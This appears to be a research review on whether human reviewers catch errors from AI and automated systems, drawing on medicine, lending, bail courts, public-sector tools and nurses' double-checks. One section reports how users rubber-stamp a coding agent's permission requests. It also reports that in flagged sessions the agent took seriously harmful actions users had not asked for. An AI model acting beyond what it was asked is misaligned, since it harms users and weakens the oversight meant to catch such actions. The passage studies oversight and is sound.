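The catch rate was 34% and the false override rate was 10%. CORA alone would have given 92 wrong answers out of 736, but after the physicians' review there were 128. The physicians still did far better with CORA than without it. With one proposal in eight wrong, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than seven times the false override rate, and here it was about three times as high.

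*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases from a scan and a short history. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong.

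| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 wrong | They repeated a wrong diagnosis | They departed from a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | 35% | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 6–9% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly improved on working alone, by 12.2 percentage points. Radiologists in that group rejected 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but this overstates their catch rate, because a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and write down another. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have lost more right answers by departing from it than they gained. This puts the catch rate in the step-by-step group below about 37%.

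Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free recommendations.

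Both groups had the same advice on the other three cases, so the gap probably comes from the altered ones, where it would be about 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of wrong advice but can't show whether these doctors would have done better without AI. It also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

### Breast screening, from 2023 to 2026

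*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

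| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that reports these figures, cautions against applying them to clinics because the experiment used a simulated AI and a preset error rate.

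Later work used real products and separated the kinds of error. In a small pilot study, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the results, published in July 2026, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less often, and for slightly less time, at these cancers. The AI's false alarms did not mislead them. On 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, they correctly cleared more women with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

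Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied a role closer to that of a second approver. Four radiologists reread mammograms from 220 women, which included 95 cancers, after either an AI or another radiologist had marked anything suspicious. Across AI and human first readers combined, the second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%) and 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). They wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings (5%). These rates are approximate because the paper's counts don't quite match its reported rate of agreement between readers.

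Sossavi and colleagues found that when first readings were equally wrong, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn the AI's as a colleague's. This does not fit well with a simple account in which people defer to machines more than to each other. Final decisions were still less accurate after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised many more false alarms than the second readers could remove. The AI's manufacturer took part in the study.

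### What the Swedish screening trial can show

A process that includes review of AI output can work well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance.

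The trial compared two complete processes, one of which used AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. The improvement could have come from better marking, from giving the riskiest mammograms more attention, or from radiologists correcting the AI.

If the AI alone would have flagged 75 of every 100 cancers and the radiologists accepted all of those, they would have needed to catch 22% of the remaining 25 to reach 80.5. If the AI would have flagged 80, catching 2.5% of the rest would have been enough. The published totals are consistent with both catch rates. A hospital can reasonably cite the trial as evidence for adopting a similar screening process, but not as evidence that its radiologists will notice when the AI is wrong.

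### Hiring, lending and law

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a sum to pay back to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

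One group decided without AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as the professionals followed both AIs equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. They no longer did so with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

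Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Like Doctor B in the earlier example, the professionals overrode many proposals but were no more likely to override the wrong ones. This result is a problem for organisations that cite frequent overrides as proof of independent review.

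The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because no single choice between two applicants was marked as discriminatory. It was also a hard test of fairness because it paid participants for picking good performers but not for treating applicants equally, though real employers often do the same. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

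In law, most of the evidence comes from errors that nobody caught before filing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but nobody knows how many other errors people removed before filing, so the catch rate cannot be calculated. In the paper's test of automated checking, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but more than half of its warnings appear to have been false alarms.

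### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the result is directly relevant to human checkpoints.

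Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows the pattern neatly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
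|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI. If so, review will add less as models become better than the people checking them. Green described the same mismatch in government. Results vary a lot around the average, however.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in October. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, this time only on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

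In 2024, neither explanations nor dividing the work between person and machine made a significant difference. In the update, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. These are correlations between studies that differ in many other ways, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. A gain over people alone can also come from accepting more of the AI's correct advice, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch its errors.

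### Why errors get through, and what helps

People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. A medical director who has just read 200 sound proposals has little reason to suspect the next one. Most of the experiments made errors far more common than they would be in a good pipeline. Errors appeared in half of the cases in the altered arm of the Pakistan trial and in 30% of those in the main part of Dratsch's experiment. The results may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work.

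In a lung pathology trial with a more realistic error rate, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. The low number is encouraging, but the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those wrong for other reasons. None of these studies varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much the rarity of errors affects whether reviewers catch them. When Sossavi and colleagues tried to make second readers more alert by telling them that the first reader was an AI, the share of cases corrected rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

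Reviewers who see a proposal first may also anchor on it, adjusting it slightly instead of forming a separate view. The usual remedy, having people judge before they see the AI's output, offers only partial protection. The dermatology physicians all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned 38 correct judgments after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after right advice. Time pressure did not make the experts give way to the AI more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

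Neither study compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements outperformed conventional resources, but human and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most before they had formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all afterwards. Judging first may therefore make reviewers slower to accept good advice as well as bad. The stronger argument for judging first is that saving the reviewer's initial answer makes it possible to see what the AI changed.

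Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Relying on the citations was still sensible on the whole, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support and 65.8% when they did not.

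*AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In the radiology experiment, doctors repeated far fewer wrong diagnoses from GPT-4 when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five possibilities. They did about as well with a bare diagnosis as with the reasoning, so the difference may have arisen because the list misled them, not because the reasoning helped. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally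 right or wrong in every format, but this restriction also excluded the cases where format was most likely to matter.

Finally, a reviewer may have nothing to check the proposal against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. The hiring and lending professionals were in this position because the AI based its grades on the same few facts they saw.

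*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped. The light would also be green for a wrong recommendation if the other models made the same mistake.

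### When catch rates were high or low

| Wrong output and reviewer | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong mammogram rating, inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 20% |
| Any wrong CORA answer, dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% |
| Cancer missed by the first reader (Sossavi and colleagues) | 38% |
| Cancer the AI did not mark (Chen) | 39% |
| Wrong mammogram rating, very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 46% |
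| False alarm by the first reader (Sossavi and colleagues) | 49% |
| Wrong CORA answer without apparent support, physician already right (Chanda and colleagues) | 92% |

The tasks differ too much for a precise ranking. The 92% stands out, but it comes from only 25 decisions, in which the physicians already knew the answer and could see that the AI's sources did not support its answer. When the physician had also started out wrong, none of CORA's 44 wrong answers led to a correct final answer. Catching an error seems to depend heavily on whether the reviewer could have solved the case unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a consistent result from a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which those further along in training were much less prone to automation bias.

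Reviewers also did better with errors they could see. A radiologist can inspect and dismiss a false alarm because it is marked on the screen, but a missed cancer has no mark to inspect. The problem is more extreme at a bank whose staff examine only the payments its fraud model flags. They may clear many false alarms, but they catch none of the frauds the model missed because they never see those payments.

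## Do reviewers catch automated errors? Records from live systems

Organisations' logs from live systems rarely record which proposals were wrong. Researchers can sometimes find out when a comparison arises by chance, for example when a system malfunctions and someone later works out what it should have shown.

### Reviewers who knew something the model did not

That happened in Allegheny County, the exception Green noted. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

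A fault made the database return zeros for some of the records the tool used, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to the end of 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls marked mandatory.

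The investigators' findings support the staff's judgment. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The same check isn't possible for the calls that staff declined.

The staff had advantages over most reviewers in the experiments. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have led staff to think they didn't need to open the records.

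The staff may not have been detecting errors. If they decided mostly on what they heard and read, a wrong score would have had less effect on them even if nobody noticed that the tool was broken. Some of the recalculated scores also reflect information that the county updated later. If investigations prompted some of those updates, staff would look more perceptive than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think the updates mattered much less than the tool's fault.

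Private information also seems to explain the best result from lending. A supplier that lets a business customer pay later is making a loan, and has to decide how much credit to allow. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a platform that uses a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer. Many suppliers' own rules restricted how far staff could depart from the recommendation. In November 2018 the researchers randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers to receive a slider that let staff raise or lower the limit if they had information that wasn't available to the model.

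Over the next few months, suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations than the others. They shifted credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more in total. Their payment defaults (bills customers did not pay on time) fell by 13% more than those of suppliers without the slider.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had the least information. For other customers, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse but brought in more orders, so staff may have knowingly accepted the risk.

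This was a test of optional overrides, not of a human checkpoint. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, and nobody had to look at each one. The test was also short, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. The platform did not save the adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. They could compare groups of suppliers but could not examine individual overrides, which would have required a review event with the original limit, the new limit and a reason.

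Other lending studies broadly agree that people add most when they know something the model does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a lender to small businesses added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to data. Without such an advantage, human discretion can reduce profit. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm working alone earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did worst on the riskier and more complex loans, which a lender would be most inclined to send to a person.

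### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether he would have come to court if released, just as a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this problem in a large city on the US East Coast, where an algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. Judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, and by law they may consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall.

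To compare a judge with the algorithm fairly, the researchers hold the release rate constant. Otherwise, a strict judge would look accurate just because she released few people. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants. The researchers compare how many of them missed court or were arrested again with how many would have if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But she detained some of those low-risk defendants, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court or been arrested again.

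The researchers estimate the missing part from other judges' decisions, in three steps:

1. The court assigns cases in a way that is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so every judge sees similar defendants.
2. Among defendants with scores below a given cutoff, some judges release more than others. Say that judges who release 90% of the group see 11% of those they release get into trouble, and that judges who release 95% see 12%.
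3. Extending that line to a release rate of 100% gives 13%, which is the estimate for the whole group, including those whom some judges detained. The researchers repeat this for many cutoffs, to match each judge's release rate.

(The percentages in this example are hypothetical.)

By this measure, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm ignores, while the other judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to start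 detaining low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court that tracked only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. Even the researchers' method is too imprecise to identify good individual judges reliably, so a court could not use it to decide who should be allowed to override.

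The estimates assume that the line extends reliably to 100% and that the judges are trying to do only what the law tells them to do. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of extending the line and with narrower definitions of misconduct. The second assumption limits the method's use in other settings. In sentencing, for example, a judge may have several legitimate aims, so a departure from a risk score need not be a mistake.

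Without random assignment, the records would have been almost useless for estimating the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. The researchers assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have got into trouble. Under these assumptions, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Most insurers and banks that keep override logs have roughly the same problem, unless they assign files to reviewers at random or pay to find out the right answer.

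### What a low override rate can mean

Unlike the bail judges, who disagreed often, clerks in Poland's job centres rarely rejected their software's results. In 2014, the centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third group, about 30% of the total, were often offered little. Clerks could reject the software's result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which they did so in just under one case in 100.

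Suppose that clerks overrode exactly ten results in every 1,000. The catch rate depends on how many of the 1,000 results were wrong, which nobody measured:

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Highest possible catch rate | Lowest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 200 | 5% | 0% |

Ten overrides could have corrected every error if the software was nearly perfect. If it was often wrong, the clerks left almost all its errors uncorrected. In either case, they might have overridden only correct results.

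There is good reason to suspect that review in Poland was passive. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked time to consider the results, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system used.

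Even so, none of this gives an error rate. The right group for an unemployed person depends partly on what help the state wants to ration, so two careful clerks could disagree without either being wrong. The log may also miss some of the clerks' influence. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions were adjusted to suit the unemployed person. If a clerk did this by choosing different answers in the computer-based interview, the software would produce the result the clerk wanted and the log would show agreement.

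The evidence from Catalonia is harder to interpret. Prisons there use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself, be violent in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview inmates every six months and enter the answers, and about a hundred "validators" then confirm or change the resulting risk level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agreed with the tool in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

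A 2014 evaluation found that the tool had rated as medium or high risk 77% of the inmates who later reoffended, but also 43% of those who did not. Because relatively few inmates reoffended, more than four in five of these ratings were false alarms. The Catalan government has since revised the tool. A later audit, *Auditoria algorisme RisCanvi*, found that it still failed to give a high-risk rating to between 40% and 100% of the inmates who went on to show the behaviour it was meant to predict, depending on the type of behaviour.

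The validators did not necessarily miss all those errors. An inmate with a real 20% chance of reoffending will probably not reoffend, so a validator who agreed that he was a medium risk could have been right. A risk estimate can only be judged over many inmates with the same rating. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts, so the validators may agree with it because they would have reached the same view unaided, or they may be approving whatever appears on the screen. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024), Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company carried out a critical audit, said there were no data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

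A change in the system's recommendations can help tell these explanations apart. US immigration officers used a risk tool to help decide whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. If officers had previously agreed with it because it matched their own judgment, they should then have overridden it much more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that they became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Officers may have taken the change as an instruction from above, but either way their high agreement rate was not evidence that the tool was accurate.

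Bail courts provide similar evidence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, so a judge's agreement with the algorithm is not an independent second opinion. Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal afterward, and misconduct changed little.

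### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents have produced some of the highest agreement rates on record. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March, Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) cited an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The two figures may not come from comparable samples, so they don't establish that users are becoming less careful.

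Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but it also says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about. The 39% rejection rate does not show that users catch errors in plans, since a user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

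The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that users have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A company reporting a 97% approval rate for its own staff would also need to report how many actions no one was asked to review.

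Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test, which most of these records lack. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

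An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own code and might have taken more care if they had been. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining its decision to make auto mode the default. It does not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check blocked in this experiment, so there is no false override rate to compare with the catch rates. Still, 13.6% is lower than almost any figure from the medical experiments, perhaps partly because dangerous commands were rare in this test, as they would be in real use.

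Anthropic's records of real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

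In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, which removes the person from most individual decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but there is little evidence on how well they do this. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It found fairly strong evidence on agents that only look things up and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that can change a system's configuration, where a wrong approval could take a service down.

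## Do second approvers, required reasons and personal accountability improve review?

Organisations whose reviewers approve nearly everything seldom remove the checkpoint, and more often add a second approver, ask reviewers for a reason, or tell them they will have to answer for mistakes. Each of these measures produces a fuller record, whether or not anyone catches more errors.

### When a second check multiplies protection

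Suppose two medical directors each miss 30% of wrong denials. If they miss errors independently, the second also misses 30% of the errors the first missed, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% get past both. If the second sees the first one's approval and copies it, the miss rate stays at 30%.

Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose half of the wrong denials are easy and each director misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each still misses 30% overall, but both now miss the same 13%, even if they never speak. If the hospital left the therapy notes out of the file, neither director can catch an error that only those notes would reveal.

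A second approver also gets a second chance to overrule a correct proposal. Take 1,000 proposed denials, of which 100 are wrong, and two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct proposals:

| Arrangement | Wrong denials sent | Correct denials changed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Two reviewers, and either can stop a denial | 9 | 88 | 97 |
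| Two reviewers, and both must agree to stop it | 51 | 2 | 53 |

Most organisations use the rule in the third row, which requires every approver to say yes. That rule is right if a wrong denial does far more harm than a wrong payment, but here it produces almost as many wrong decisions as no review.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. In a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required an independent check, in which the first nurse doesn't tell the second what to expect. The nurses checked independently for 36 of them (1%). For another 92.5%, a second nurse checked the dose after the first had shared some of the details, such as the name of the drug.

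Where policy required a double-check, doses that got one had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 for doses that didn't. These counts include departures from hospital procedure. Few doses went without a required double-check, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Nurses sometimes asked for a double-check on drugs that didn't require one, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses without one. Nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful, but the doses could also have differed in other ways.

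In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the review mainly showed a lack of good research. The patient safety organisation ECRI lists more favourable results, including a study in which independent checks caught 95% of errors that researchers had planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders.

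A 2026 simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals tested independent checks directly, again with planted errors. One nurse caught 66.3% of the errors and two caught 77.7%. Two fully independent checks at the single nurse's rate would have caught about 89%, so adding the second nurse achieved roughly half of the possible gain. The second check took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

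A second check helped only experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a second check. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a second check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means that people make less effort when they share a task.

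Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* described similar problems: deferring to senior colleagues, feeling less responsible, checking on autopilot and lacking time. These problems may not appear in the record. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. In Sydney, a log with two names per dose would have shown about 94% compliance.

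### Pairs who supervise a machine

A second approver in an automated pipeline can defer to the machine or to the first approver. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on a simulated flight. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

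On average, students followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events it failed to announce. Pairs did no better than individuals. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction nor telling students beforehand that they must verify had any effect. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but didn't help students notice the events the aid missed.

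The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment doesn't show what an undistracted partner could do. The setup may still resemble an office where the second approver has other work.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant, where they could compare the automation's diagnoses with the raw data. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses, while those who thought they shared the job with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125.

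If two people had each checked as diligently as those working alone, and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. The pairs therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, much like the nurses. With so few participants, even that gain could be due to chance. The automation never failed, so the experiment counted checks rather than errors caught. Cymek and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and others in 2007 and Manzey and others in 2013, in which people who thought they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures.

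People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), participants looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and those working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups took their time and looked at almost the whole board. An insurer that logged how long its doctors kept a file open and how far they scrolled might therefore not detect this kind of loafing.

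### Two mistaken payments at Citi

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake it also repaid the loan's principal with its own money, sending them nearly $900 million in total. The payment had passed a three-person process in which one employee entered it, a second checked it and a manager approved it.

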